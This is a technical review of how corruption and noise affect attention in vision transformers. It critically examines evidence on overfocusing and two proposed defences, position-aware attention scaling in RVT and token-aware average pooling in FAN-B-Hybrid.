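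If RVT-Ti relies on five tokens per image, a random mask of 20 patches misses all five about 58% of the time. If attention still shifts in those cases, the cause cannot be the loss of the favoured tokens. Either the noise patches attract attention themselves, or their effects spread to the favoured tokens through earlier layers. Sorting the existing attention maps by whether the mask covered a favoured token would show whether such shifts occur.

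### Where in the network the shift occurs

In *SATA*, Nikzad, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared clean and corrupted images block by block, using only the class token's row of the attention map, the row DeiT's classifier depends on. Their example shows one goldfinch photograph and its corrupted copy at the highest severity in three blocks of DeiT-B. Averaged over all corruption types and severities, the similarity between clean and corrupted rows dropped significantly in the later blocks.

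However, the broader test used SATA-B, which is DeiT-B with the paper's own module added. The module regroups tokens in the last four of the 12 blocks, so some of the blocks where the paper reports low similarity are ones the module modifies. The paper also reports that the module raises DeiT-B's clean accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9% without retraining. That jump is large enough that the similarity measurement should be repeated independently on an unmodified DeiT-B.

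A drop in later blocks would still make sense. Damage from earlier layers accumulates, and in FAN the dark columns are clearest in the deep layers, where a peaked row would lose the most similarity if its top token changed. Other measures in those blocks can stay similar even when the class token's row does not. Nikzad and colleagues also scored each patch token on how its average value relates to those of the tokens linked to it by attention. The similarity of these scores between clean and corrupted images averaged above 0.8 through the same blocks.

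*Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (Shi, Song et al., 2022) shows attention maps under noise, blur, digital and weather corruptions. On a clean photograph of an airplane, the attention of the paper's baseline model roughly covers the plane. The maps become noisier under corruption, and under severe snow the attention misses the plane and highlights the snow.

The baseline is RVT*, a small RVT that uses an approximation of self-attention to reduce computation. The approximation makes the model somewhat less robust, raising mCE from 58.2 to 60.4, so its maps may be less steady than those of a standard RVT. The paper also uses the pictures to promote its own proposed replacement for self-attention, and it gives no stability score for them. They are still useful because they show what attention moved towards, which a similarity score cannot.

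### Does corruption concentrate attention or spread it?

Similarity measures whether attention has moved, and entropy measures how concentrated it is, so attention can move a lot without its entropy changing. If noise swapped the first two scores in the worked row, the similarity would fall to 0.10 but the entropy would stay the same. In the row as given, noise moves the attention and also spreads it out a little, raising the effective number of tokens from 1.7 to 2.4.

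Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, measured the entropy of every attention row in every head of a ViT-B/16 and averaged it within each layer. They compared clean images with copies under Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, then did the same for models they had fine-tuned on blurred or noisy images at severity levels 1, 2 and 4.

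For both corruptions, the difference in entropy is negative in the early layers and positive later. The meaning of these signs depends on the order of subtraction, which is inconsistent in the paper. Gao and colleagues first write that a negative difference suggests more centralised attention on corrupted images, which implies corrupted minus clean. They then interpret the original model's large positive difference under blur as lower entropy on blurred images, which implies clean minus corrupted. The captions mention the original image first but don't make the order clear.

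The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about deep layers:

| Order of subtraction | Early layers on corrupted images | Later layers on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted minus clean | More concentrated | More spread out |
| Clean minus corrupted | More spread out | More concentrated |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning on blur may help a model focus on more specific patches. This fits an entropy difference calculated as corrupted minus clean, which would mean that the original model's attention spreads out most under blur and that fine-tuning reduces the spread. Two of the three statements therefore favour this order, but recomputing the entropies is the only safe way to decide.

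Whether corruption spreads out or further concentrates attention in deep layers matters for the overfocusing account. Penalising concentration is an odd response if attention spreads out, since the failure is then a loss of focus, but the case for a penalty is stronger if attention becomes more concentrated. Under both readings, early and late layers react in opposite directions, so a single average over all layers would hide much of the effect.

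### Evidence that attention copes

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about natural corruption. They paired small DeiT models with ResNets of similar size, trained both with the same recipe, and selected 10,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly. They then corrupted a random set of patches in each image, using all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at the highest severity. The fooling rate is the percentage of these corrupted images that a model misclassified.

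| Corrupted patches (of 196) | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 96 | 7.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| 160 | 22.1% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 56.4% |
| 196 | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |

DeiT did better in every row. To explain this, Gu and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines attention maps from successive layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the class token. When corrupted patches covered the main object, DeiT-tiny attended to them less. When the corrupted patches were in the background, attention stayed on the object. ResNet's feature maps responded to corrupted patches as they did to any others.

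A single patch optimised to cause an error fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%, and rollout maps showed DeiT's attention moving towards the patch. When Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a temperature slightly above 1, a milder version of halving them, the attack succeeded less often, with little loss of clean accuracy. This supports the softmax explanation for attacks that work by capturing attention, but it does not establish whether the temperature also helps against ordinary noise.

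Paul and Chen used Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that most affect a class score, to compare a ViT L-16 with BiT, a large convolutional network, on whole corrupted images. On eight ImageNet-C images with corruptions of varying severity, the transformer's heat maps still covered a broad part of the scene, and its confidence in the correct class ranged from 59.6% to 99.8%. They attribute these results to the transformer's use of global context.

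This is weak evidence of stable attention. Paul and Chen chose only images that the transformer classified correctly and BiT got wrong. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the same transformer classified only 39.1% of images correctly, compared with 85.2% of clean images. Grad-CAM also depends on gradients as well as attention, and Paul and Chen did not measure how similar the maps were to those for the clean images. The corrupted patches in Gu and colleagues' opening figure also come from images that DeiT classified correctly.

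In a stronger experiment, Paul and Chen hid random square regions in 1,000 images. Hiding 10% of the image cut the transformer's accuracy from 83% to 81.4%, and hiding half cut it to 60.4%. BiT's accuracy fell from 79% to 75% with 10% hidden and to 52% with half hidden. The transformer's loss of 1.6 points at 10% is far smaller than RVT-Ti's loss when Guo and colleagues covered the same share of the image with noise.

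### Type, severity and extent

Much of this disagreement disappears when the experiments are grouped by how they corrupted the image, starting with how much of it they damaged. Each attention score depends on two patches, so if 32 of 196 patches are corrupted, 70% of the scores in the first layer involve no damaged patch. The share falls to 26% with 96 corrupted patches and to zero when the whole image is noisy. With partial damage, clean tokens can still attend to each other, as Gu and colleagues observed. Whole-image noise changes every query and key, and Guo and colleagues found low similarity in FAN under this condition.

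The count applies only to the first layer of a plain transformer, since later layers mix damaged tokens with clean ones. RVT's early convolutions can also spread damage to neighbouring patches before attention starts. This and the model's small size may be among the reasons occlusion affected RVT-Ti so badly. Paul and Chen's ViT L-16 has about 28 times as many parameters as RVT-Ti and was pretrained on a much larger dataset.

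The type of damage matters just as much. Natural corruption of a patch usually leaves a weaker version of the original content. Adding severe noise to a tenth of the patches lowered RVT-Ti's confidence on the example image by only 2.5 points, which Guo and colleagues note is consistent with Gu and colleagues' findings. Replacing the patches with noise removes the content and adds a strong, unfamiliar pattern. Guo and colleagues also report that this harms a model more than dropping the patches, so part of the harm comes from the added noise. Paul and Chen hid compact squares, while Guo and colleagues scattered their noise patches across the image, which leaves more boundaries between damaged and intact areas.

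Snow covers the whole image and has its own structure, so a model can mistake it for content. This could explain why attention in Shi and colleagues' baseline moved towards the corruption, while DeiT's attention moved away from isolated corrupted patches.

Severity probably affects attention through the tipping point in the worked row. Attention looks robust until severity passes that point, and then the dominant tokens change, so experiments at mild and severe levels could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. No published work seems to plot attention stability against severity for an unmodified model, though ImageNet-C's five severity levels would make this easy.

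Attention rollout also accounts for the information that each token carries forward unchanged, which softens the effect of a shift in any one layer. Similarity scores fall with every change in attention, including useful ones. Suppose a clean row has weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and corruption makes the second token worthless. Ideally, the model would drop that token and share its weight among the others in proportion, giving 0.71, 0, 0.14 and 0.14. The cosine similarity between the two rows is 0.87. A model that ignores corrupted patches perfectly will therefore still show some attention shift, and a model with a similarity of 1 may be giving corrupted patches the same weight as clean ones.

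### Mostly noise, hardly any blur

ImageNet-C has more types of blur than of noise, but the evidence on attention is heavily tilted towards noise.

| Work | Model | Damage | Form of the evidence | Separate result for blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, on overfocusing | FAN-B-Hybrid | Gaussian noise | Distribution of similarities | No |
| Guo and colleagues, on occlusion | RVT-Ti | 10% of patches replaced by noise | Similarities and accuracy | No |
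| Nikzad and colleagues | SATA-B | All ImageNet-C types, averaged | Similarity by block | No |
| Shi and colleagues | RVT* | Four corruption families | Pictures | Pictures only |
| Gu and colleagues | DeiT-tiny | Corrupted patches | Rollout pictures | No |
| Paul and Chen | ViT L-16 | Eight corrupted images | Gradient heat maps | No |
| Gao and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur | Entropy by layer | Yes |

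Only Gao and colleagues plot blur separately, and they plot entropy, which does not measure where attention goes. Gaussian blur is also one of the extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for tuning, not one of the four blurs in its main benchmark.

Blur deserves more attention because the models do badly on it. In Guo and colleagues' results, FAN-B-Hybrid's corruption error, relative to AlexNet, averages 38.7 over the three noise types and 54.5 over the four blur types. Its error is highest on frosted-glass blur, at 64.0, out of all 15 corruptions. In Paul and Chen's results at the highest severity, ViT L-16 classified 36.7% of images correctly under defocus blur and 36.3% under frosted-glass blur, compared with 39.1% under Gaussian noise.

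Conclusions about noise may not extend to blur. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 10,000 blurred images, and its accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Its accuracy on noisy images hardly changed, and training on noise did little to improve accuracy on blurred images, so the model apparently has to learn to handle the two separately.

Noise and blur could affect attention differently. Noise changes each patch independently, so it can raise one token's score above another's roughly at random. Blur removes fine detail and makes neighbouring patches more alike, which would tend to make their keys more similar and narrow the gaps between their scores. High-norm tokens tend to appear in patches that resemble their neighbours, so blur might create more candidates for them, while noise might stop a smooth patch of sky from becoming one. These are predictions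 from the mechanism, and measuring token norms and attention stability under the four ImageNet-C blurs would test them.

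## Position-aware attention scaling in Robust Vision Transformer

Noise changes an attention map by changing the scores that go into softmax, so one possible defence is to adjust those scores first. Mao and colleagues added such an adjustment, position-aware attention scaling (PAAS), to RVT in 2021. They designed it mainly as a new way to encode patch positions, because their tests suggested that existing encodings did little for robustness.

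### The tests behind the design

Mao and colleagues started from DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, and changed one component at a time. They tested each version on clean images and under FGSM, a single-step attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error. The table shows the versions with different position encodings.

| Position encoding in DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
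|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 15.8 |
| Learned vector for each position (the original) | 72.2 | 22.3 |
| Fixed sine and cosine pattern | 72.0 | 21.9 |
| Learned, based on relative position | 71.8 | 22.3 |
| Computed from the image | 72.4 | 21.5 |

The model needs some position encoding. Without one, it also lost 8 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings that a model has to recognise mostly by shape. But accuracy under attack differed by only 0.8 points among the four encodings. The encoding computed from the image did best on clean images and worst under attack. Mao and colleagues suggest that it is fragile because altering the image also alters the encoding. They therefore looked for an encoding that an attacker could not disturb.

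A difference of 0.8 points in one tiny model is thin evidence for that explanation. The original learned vectors don't depend on the image either, so independence from the image can't be what separates PAAS from them. A better argument concerns how position enters the score. An ordinary model adds a position vector p to each token's content x. If we ignore the learned query and key matrices, the score between tokens i and j is

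(xᵢ + pᵢ) · (xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ + xᵢ·pⱼ + pᵢ·xⱼ + pᵢ·pⱼ

The two middle terms mix content with position, so noise in the content disturbs them too. Mao and colleagues wanted to separate content from position and remove these mixed correlations.

Other components mattered far more in the same tests. Replacing the class token with average pooling raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy under attack from 22.3% to 28.4%, and adding a convolution to the small two-layer network raised it to 31.9%. Increasing the number of attention heads to eight and halving the resolution for the last two blocks each helped, but placing early blocks at high resolution cut accuracy under attack to about 17%. The plain RVT-Ti, which combines the helpful changes, reaches 78.4% on clean images and an mCE of 58.2, compared with 72.2% and 71.1 for DeiT-Ti, though it also has 8.6 million parameters to DeiT-Ti's 5.7 million. RVT therefore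 had most of its advantage before PAAS was added.

### Multiplying each score by a learned number

PAAS changes the attention formula in one place:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ⊙ (W_p / √d)) V

The symbol ⊙ means that the two matrices are multiplied entry by entry. W_p is an N by N matrix of learned numbers, and its entry in row i and column j scales the score between the patches at positions i and j. After training, these numbers are the same for every image. If every entry were 1, the formula would reduce to ordinary attention.

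Mao and colleagues describe W_p as a soft attention mask. They say the model learns small multipliers for pairs of positions that are irrelevant to classification, and these filter out the false matches that an altered image produces. They illustrate this with the attention of the third patch in the third block, where an adversarial image activates unrelated regions in the ordinary model and PAAS suppresses them. The example covers only one row of one attention map in an early block, whereas Guo and colleagues found overfocusing clearest in FAN's deeper layers.

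### A small multiplier is not a mask

A mask should reduce a position's weight whatever its score. A small multiplier instead pulls the score towards zero, and a score of zero still earns a positive weight. For two tokens with scores of 3 and −2, the treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, −2 | 99.3%, 0.7% |
| Both scores multiplied by 0.1 | 0.3, −0.2 | 62.2%, 37.8% |
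| Only the second multiplied by 0.1 | 3, −0.2 | 96.1%, 3.9% |
| Only the first multiplied by 0.1 | 0.3, −2 | 90.9%, 9.1% |
| 2.3 subtracted from the second | 3, −4.3 | 99.93%, 0.07% |

In the third row, the second position's weight grows almost sixfold even though PAAS marks that position as unimportant. Subtracting a positive number from the score would lower the weight, as the word "mask" implies, because softmax turns subtraction into division. Subtracting 2.3 divides a token's weight relative to the other tokens by about ten, whether its score was positive or negative.

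This explanation works better for large positive scores. Suppose an irrelevant patch scores 5 because of noise, a useful patch scores 4 and the other 194 score 0. Ordinary attention gives the irrelevant patch 37% of the weight and the useful one 14%. Multiplying the irrelevant patch's score by 0.1 changes these shares to 0.7% and 22%. The irrelevant patch loses its advantage but still gets close to the 0.5% it would have if all patches were weighted equally.

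The effect of the multipliers therefore depends on where the scores lie relative to zero, whereas ordinary softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If both scores in the table were 10 higher, at 13 and 8, multiplying the second by 0.1 would leave it with almost no weight. Keys usually include a learned bias, a constant vector added to every key, and the dot product of a query with that bias shifts all the scores in the query's row by the same amount. Training could therefore make nearly all the scores positive, and the multipliers would then behave much as Mao and colleagues describe. Counting the negative scores at positions with small multipliers in a trained RVT would show whether this happens.

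### The released code and its parameter count

The formula has a single matrix, but one copy of the RVT code gives each attention head in each PAAS block its own matrix of 196 × 196 = 38,416 numbers. This copy, *robust_models.py*, comes from a project that tests other kinds of attention. The code also passes every number through a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, so in this version PAAS can shrink a score but not enlarge it or reverse its sign.

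Most of the growth the paper lists comes from more blocks and heads. A star marks the models with PAAS and the extra augmentation.

| Model | PAAS blocks in the code | Heads per block | Added parameters (millions) | Size in the paper without and with the additions (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-Ti* | 10 | 6 | 2.3 | 8.6, 10.9 |
| RVT-S* | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 22.1, 23.3 |
| RVT-B* | 5 | 12 | 2.3 | 86.2, 91.8 |

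The last two of RVT-Ti's 12 blocks process only 49 tokens, so a matrix built for 196 tokens doesn't fit them. PAAS makes the model 27% larger but barely increases computation, because it adds only one multiplication per attention score.

RVT-B* reportedly has 5.6 million more parameters than RVT-B, which fits PAAS in all 12 blocks (5.5 million), but the code uses it in only five. This matters for the later evidence on overfocusing, because using PAAS in only five blocks would leave the deeper layers with ordinary attention.

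Each matrix also works for only one number of tokens. A 384-pixel image in 16-pixel patches gives 576 tokens, so each matrix would need 331,776 entries, almost nine times as many. A street scene of 2048 by 1024 pixels gives 8,192 tokens and 67 million entries for each head in each block, which is more than the total number of parameters in FAN-B-Hybrid. Ordinary position embeddings need only one vector per token, and a model can resize them for a larger image by interpolating between neighbouring positions. PAAS would need to interpolate over the positions of both the query and the key, and the matrix would still grow with the square of the number of tokens.

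### Consequences for concentration and stability

If every multiplier in a head were 0.5, PAAS would halve the scores and flatten the rows of the attention map, but training could undo this by doubling the query vectors. PAAS therefore adds something to ordinary attention only when the multipliers differ, and those differences can concentrate attention as easily as spread it. For example, if all 196 tokens score 5, ordinary attention gives each of them 0.5% of the weight. With a multiplier of 1 at one position and 0.1 everywhere else, that position receives 32%. If the multipliers favoured the same position in every row, the attention map would show a vertical line in the same place for every image.

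PAAS could plausibly steady attention because it multiplies any noise in a score along with the score itself. In the worked row of the previous section, noise turned scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1 into 2, 3.5, 1 and 1, and the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy attention weights fell to 0.27. With a multiplier of 0.1 on the second position, the noisy score there becomes 0.35 instead of 3.5. The first token then keeps the largest weight, at 52%, and the similarity is 0.91.

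That result depends on the noise hitting a position the model had already learned to discount. W_p doesn't change with where the damage is in an image. If the multiplier of 0.1 applied to the first position, the useful token would receive only 15% of the weight even in the clean row. A small multiplier suits only a pair of positions that rarely matters across the training set, but objects can appear in many parts of a photograph. Noise over the whole image also damages the positions that PAAS doesn't scale down.

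RVT-B is the model with PAAS that researchers have examined for overfocusing, and Guo and colleagues found that it concentrates its attention more than FAN, which doesn't use PAAS. Their RVT-B appears to be the starred version, whose reported size suggests PAAS in every block, including the last, where they saw the pattern. If their model followed the code instead, its last layer used ordinary attention, and the finding is weaker evidence about PAAS. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that PAAS causes overfocusing, because the two designs differ in many other ways. A fair test would compare the same RVT-B with and without PAAS, measuring the entropy of its attention rows and how much weight goes to the top five columns.

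### What PAAS achieves alone

Mao and colleagues isolated PAAS in one experiment. They trained RVT-Ti with either ordinary learned position embeddings or PAAS, applied in the first block, the first five or the first ten. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under FGSM.

| Blocks with position encoding | Learned embeddings (%) | PAAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 78.2, 34.1 | 78.4, 34.3 |
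| First five | 78.4, 34.6 | 78.6, 35.2 |
| First ten | 78.4, 34.8 | 78.6, 35.3 |

When applied in all ten blocks that process 196 tokens, PAAS raises clean accuracy by 0.2 points and accuracy under attack by 0.5 points, which is about 100 and 250 more correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. PAAS is ahead in all three comparisons, which is some evidence of a real gain, but Mao and colleagues report one result per setting, and two training runs of the same model can differ by a few tenths of a point. Applying ordinary embeddings in ten blocks instead of one helped about as much as switching to PAAS did.

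The experiment measures an adversarial attack, so it doesn't show whether PAAS alone helps against blur, snow or ordinary noise.

### Patch-wise augmentation and the ImageNet-C results

The results on corrupted images come from models that combine PAAS with patch-wise augmentation. Ordinary augmentation transforms a whole training image at once, so every patch changes in the same way. To vary the relations between patches too, Mao and colleagues then apply three transformations to individual patches, each with a probability of 10%: a slight crop resized to fill the patch, a horizontal flip and Gaussian noise. On average, about 20 of an image's 196 patches receive noise, and about 53 receive at least one of the three transformations.

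This augmentation accounts for most of the gain under attack. RVT-Ti with both additions (RVT-Ti*) reaches 42.7% under FGSM, 7.9 points above the plain version. In a separate test of different combinations of the patch transformations, the models scored between 41.3% and 42.0%. Even if those models included PAAS, the augmentation must have added at least 6 points, compared with half a point from PAAS. The model with all three transformations scored 41.7% in that test, a point below RVT-Ti* in the main results. This difference is larger than the effect of PAAS, and either the test left PAAS out or the same model has two scores.

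On ImageNet-C, where Mao and colleagues report only the combined effect, the gains are modest and shrink as the models grow.

| Model | mCE without the additions | mCE with both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-Ti | 58.2 | 57.0 | −1.2 |
| RVT-S | 50.1 | 49.4 | −0.7 |
| RVT-B | 47.3 | 46.8 | −0.5 |

RVT-Ti had the largest gain, but better general accuracy could explain most of it. Its mCE improved by 1.2 points, or about one more correct answer per hundred corrupted images, while its clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The larger models gained very little clean accuracy. RVT-B gained 0.2 points on clean images and about 0.4 on corrupted ones, so a small benefit specific to corruption is possible. Results on the other benchmarks are also mixed. RVT-S improved from 24.1% to 25.7% on ImageNet-A but fell from 35.0% to 34.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

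Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, so the augmentation overlaps with the benchmark, the same objection that Mao and colleagues raise against RandAugment. However, the noise they add has a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Training with such faint noise is unlikely to prepare the model for severe noise, but it could still make the model less sensitive to small disturbances in a patch, and that benefit would not come from PAAS.

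RVT and its starred version may also differ in whether they encode position explicitly. The plain model in *robust_models.py* has no position embedding, and the parameter counts in the paper are consistent with this, since an embedding would bring RVT-B to 86.4 million parameters instead of 86.2 million. If only the starred model has an explicit position encoding, part of its gain could come from having any encoding, and ordinary embeddings might have provided that part with far fewer parameters.

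Separating these effects for RVT-Ti would take little work because Mao and colleagues have already trained versions with PAAS alone and with ordinary embeddings alone, which reach 78.6% and 78.4% clean accuracy. Running both on ImageNet-C and comparing their attention maps on clean and corrupted copies of the same images would show how PAAS affects accuracy and attention under corruption.

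## Token-aware average pooling

Token-aware average pooling (TAP), which Guo and colleagues proposed in their paper on overfocusing, mixes each token with some of its neighbours in the image just before self-attention. This changes the tokens that produce the attention scores, whereas PAAS rescales the scores after a layer has computed them. Earlier models such as CvT and MViTv2 also mixed neighbouring tokens, but they applied the same rule everywhere. TAP calculates a separate mixture for every token in every block.

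### From tokens to pooled tokens

The tokens enter as a grid with H rows and W columns, and each token is a vector of C numbers. In FAN-B-Hybrid, H and W are 14 and C is 448. TAP sends this grid through K parallel branches. The first branch leaves the tokens unchanged. Every other branch replaces each token with the average of nine tokens in a 3 by 3 pattern centred on it, and the branches differ in how far apart the nine tokens are. This spacing is the dilation d, which runs from 0 in the unchanged branch to K − 1. The default is K = 4:

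| Dilation | Tokens averaged | Area they span (tokens) | Width on a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 by 1 | 16 pixels |
| 1 | 9 | 3 by 3 | 48 pixels |
| 2 | 9 | 5 by 5 | 80 pixels |
| 3 | 9 | 7 by 7 | 112 pixels |

A small network called the dilation predictor calculates how much each branch contributes. Its first 3 by 3 convolution reduces every token from C numbers to K, and its second turns these into K scores. In Guo and colleagues' diagram of the module, a softmax follows the second convolution, so each token's branch weights are positive and sum to 1. The output for token i is

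z′ᵢ = Σ_d wᵢ,d · P_d(z)ᵢ

where P_d(z)ᵢ is the result of the branch with dilation d at that token and wᵢ,d is its weight.

Suppose the predictor gives one token scores of 0, 1.6, 1.1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the four branches hold the values 2, 5, 4 and 1 in the first of the token's 448 entries, the new value there is

0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.0

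The same four weights apply to the other 447 entries. The token is at the centre of every window, so it keeps 0.1 + 0.9/9 = 20% of the mixture. Its eight nearest neighbours contribute 5.6% each, the eight tokens two steps away 3.3% each, and the eight tokens three steps away 1.1% each. Thus 25 of the 49 tokens in the 7 by 7 area contribute, all along the row, the column and the two diagonals through the centre. Self-attention then uses these mixtures instead of the original tokens.

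### Spreading weight over more columns

Guo and colleagues reason that a token with little useful content could gain some from an informative neighbour, which would make more columns of the attention map worth attending to.

The effect on the scores is easiest to see with fixed 3 by 3 pooling. Keys are a linear function of the tokens, so averaging the tokens also averages their scores if the query stays the same and the layer does no rescaling. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 195 score 0, which gives the first token 94% of the weight. After pooling, that token and its eight neighbours each score 0.89 and together receive about 10%. Training can restore the focus by making the queries longer. If they grow ninefold, all nine tokens score 8 and each receives 11%. The attention row still draws on the same part of the image, but its top five columns now hold 55% of the weight instead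 of 94%.

Fixed pooling blurs every token, including those whose fine detail matters. TAP can instead give nearly all the weight to the unchanged branch for these tokens and pool widely elsewhere. Guo and colleagues note that TAP can also switch itself off this way in layers that don't overfocus.

They argue that large ordinary windows make neighbouring outputs nearly identical, and that dilation widens the window without this effect. Adjacent tokens share 6 of their 9 inputs under 3 by 3 pooling, 20 of 25 under 5 by 5 and 42 of 49 under 7 by 7. Under 3 by 3 pooling with a dilation of 2 or 3, they share none, because the two sampling patterns fall on different columns. Tokens separated by exactly the dilation distance still share six inputs.

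### Cost

Guo and colleagues count the operations in a standard self-attention layer as

4HWC² + 2(HW)²C

The first term covers the linear maps before and after attention, and the second covers the scores and the weighted sum of values. TAP adds

11HWCK + 9HWK²

The predictor's two convolutions take 9HWCK and 9HWK² of this total, the pooling takes HWCK, and the weighted sum of the branches takes another HWCK. With H = W = 14, C = 448 and K = 4, TAP needs about 3.9 million operations and self-attention about 192 million, so TAP adds 2%. The predictor accounts for over 80% of TAP's operations. The formula counts each nine-token average as one operation per output value. Counting all nine additions in the three pooling branches would raise the overhead to about 3%.

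The predictor has 9CK + 9K² weights per block, or about 16,000. FAN-B-Hybrid has 16 attention layers, so the predictors add about 0.26 million weights in total, which is consistent with the reported growth from 50.4 to 50.7 million parameters.

None of these weights depends on the number of tokens, so TAP, unlike PAAS, needs no extra parameters for larger images. TAP's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while part of attention's computation grows with the square of that number. By the same formulas, TAP's overhead is about 0.25% for a street scene of 8,192 tokens.

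### Which parts of TAP produce the gain

Guo and colleagues compared TAP with simpler ways of mixing neighbours, each added to every block of FAN-B-Hybrid.

| Added before self-attention | Operations (billions) | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7 | 50.4 | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| Fixed 3 by 3 average | 11.7 | 50.4 | 83.6 | 45.6 |
| Fixed 5 by 5 average | 11.7 | 50.4 | 82.7 | 45.5 |
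| 3 by 3 convolution | 17.3 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 45.9 |
| 5 by 5 convolution | 27.4 | 130.7 | 84.4 | 45.8 |
| TAP with different kernel sizes | 11.8 | 50.7 | 84.1 | 45.5 |
| TAP with dilation | 11.8 | 50.7 | 84.3 | 44.9 |

Plain averaging, with no learned weights, lowers mCE by 0.5 or 0.6 points, about half of TAP's 1.2-point reduction. But it also lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points with the small window and 1.2 points with the large one.

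The "different kernel sizes" version keeps the predictor but widens the pooling windows with larger kernels instead of dilation. It has the same mCE as the fixed 5 by 5 average and 1.4 points more clean accuracy, so the token-specific weights seem mainly to recover the clean accuracy lost to averaging. Switching from larger kernels to dilation gives the remaining 0.6-point improvement in mCE. The comparison lacks a fixed average with dilation, which would show whether dilation needs the predictor to be useful. All of these differences are small, and the table gives one result per version.

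If one point of mCE corresponds to roughly 0.8 points of accuracy, TAP gains about 1.0 point on corrupted images and 0.4 on clean ones, which narrows the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy by about 0.6 points. The fixed 3 by 3 average gains 0.4 points on corrupted images and loses 0.3 on clean ones, which narrows the gap by about 0.7. TAP is more accurate than fixed pooling on both kinds of image, but this advantage comes more from higher accuracy overall than from a smaller drop under corruption.

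The convolutions are a weak comparison because their parameter counts match those of full convolutions, which mix all 448 channels and add 1.8 million weights per block even at 3 by 3. A depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately, would need only about 4,000 weights, fewer than TAP's predictor. Still, the 5 by 5 convolution's result is striking, with the highest clean accuracy in the table but almost no effect on mCE. A convolution could learn to average its inputs, but training on mostly clean photographs may do little to encourage this, whereas pooling averages them by design.

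An experiment by Xu, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2024) also suggests that token-specific weights matter less for robustness than mixing tokens does. In *AdaNCA*, they inserted small recurrent modules between transformer layers, in which each token repeatedly updates itself from its neighbours. A two-layer convolutional network gives each token its own weights, a design they note coincides with TAP's. AdaNCA's weights combine four learned filters over the same neighbourhood, whereas TAP's combine averages over different neighbourhoods.

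They tested the module in a Swin-T trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and also measured accuracy under adversarial attack as a share of clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack, as a share of clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 86.6 | 12.3 |
| With the module, filters simply added together | 86.7 | 22.0 |
| With the module, token-specific weights | 87.2 | 22.4 |

Token-specific weights accounted for most of the gain in clean accuracy but almost none of the gain under attack. The evidence for TAP is indirect because the module differs from TAP in several ways and these figures don't cover ordinary corruptions.

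### Noise, blur and the smoothing effect

TAP's gain is uneven across ImageNet-C. The table gives the average change in corruption error when Guo and colleagues added TAP alone to FAN-B-Hybrid.

| Corruption family | Average change in corruption error |
|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | −3.3 |
| Blur (4 types) | +0.1 |
| Weather (4 types) | −0.7 |
| Digital (4 types) | −1.7 |

The three noise types, pixelation and JPEG compression together account for almost 90% of the total improvement. Motion blur improves by 1.8 points, but defocus blur and frosted-glass blur each get worse by 1.1 points.

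Smoothing would explain much of this without overfocusing. If the noise in neighbouring tokens is independent, averaging cancels part of it. The mixture in the worked example would keep only about 27% of the noise's original spread, and steadier tokens give steadier queries, keys and scores. The reduction must be smaller in a real network, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens and their errors are no longer independent. A blurred image has already lost its fine detail, so averaging gives no comparable benefit and could remove more of what is left.

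Both explanations could be true, since smoother tokens could also spread attention. But the corruption results are consistent with either one alone, so a fall in mCE after pooling is not good evidence that overfocusing caused the errors.

### The number of branches and where to put them

With K = 1, only the unchanged branch remains, so the model is the ordinary FAN-B-Hybrid. The mCE falls steadily as K rises to 4, then levels off. Guo and colleagues suggest that it levels off because learning weights for many candidate areas becomes difficult. They chose K = 4 because every extra branch takes more memory. The size of the token grid may also limit the gain from more branches. At a dilation of 3, all nine sampled positions lie inside the image for 64 of the 196 tokens, but at a dilation of 5, the widest in a model with K = 6, they do so for only 16.

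They chose K by its mCE on ImageNet-C itself, not on the corruptions the benchmark sets aside for tuning. mCE barely changes beyond K = 4, so this probably makes the result look only slightly better.

They also varied which layers contain TAP:

| Layers with TAP | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 46.1 |
| First 30% | 84.1 | 45.7 |
| Remaining 70% | 84.3 | 45.0 |
| All | 84.3 | 44.9 |

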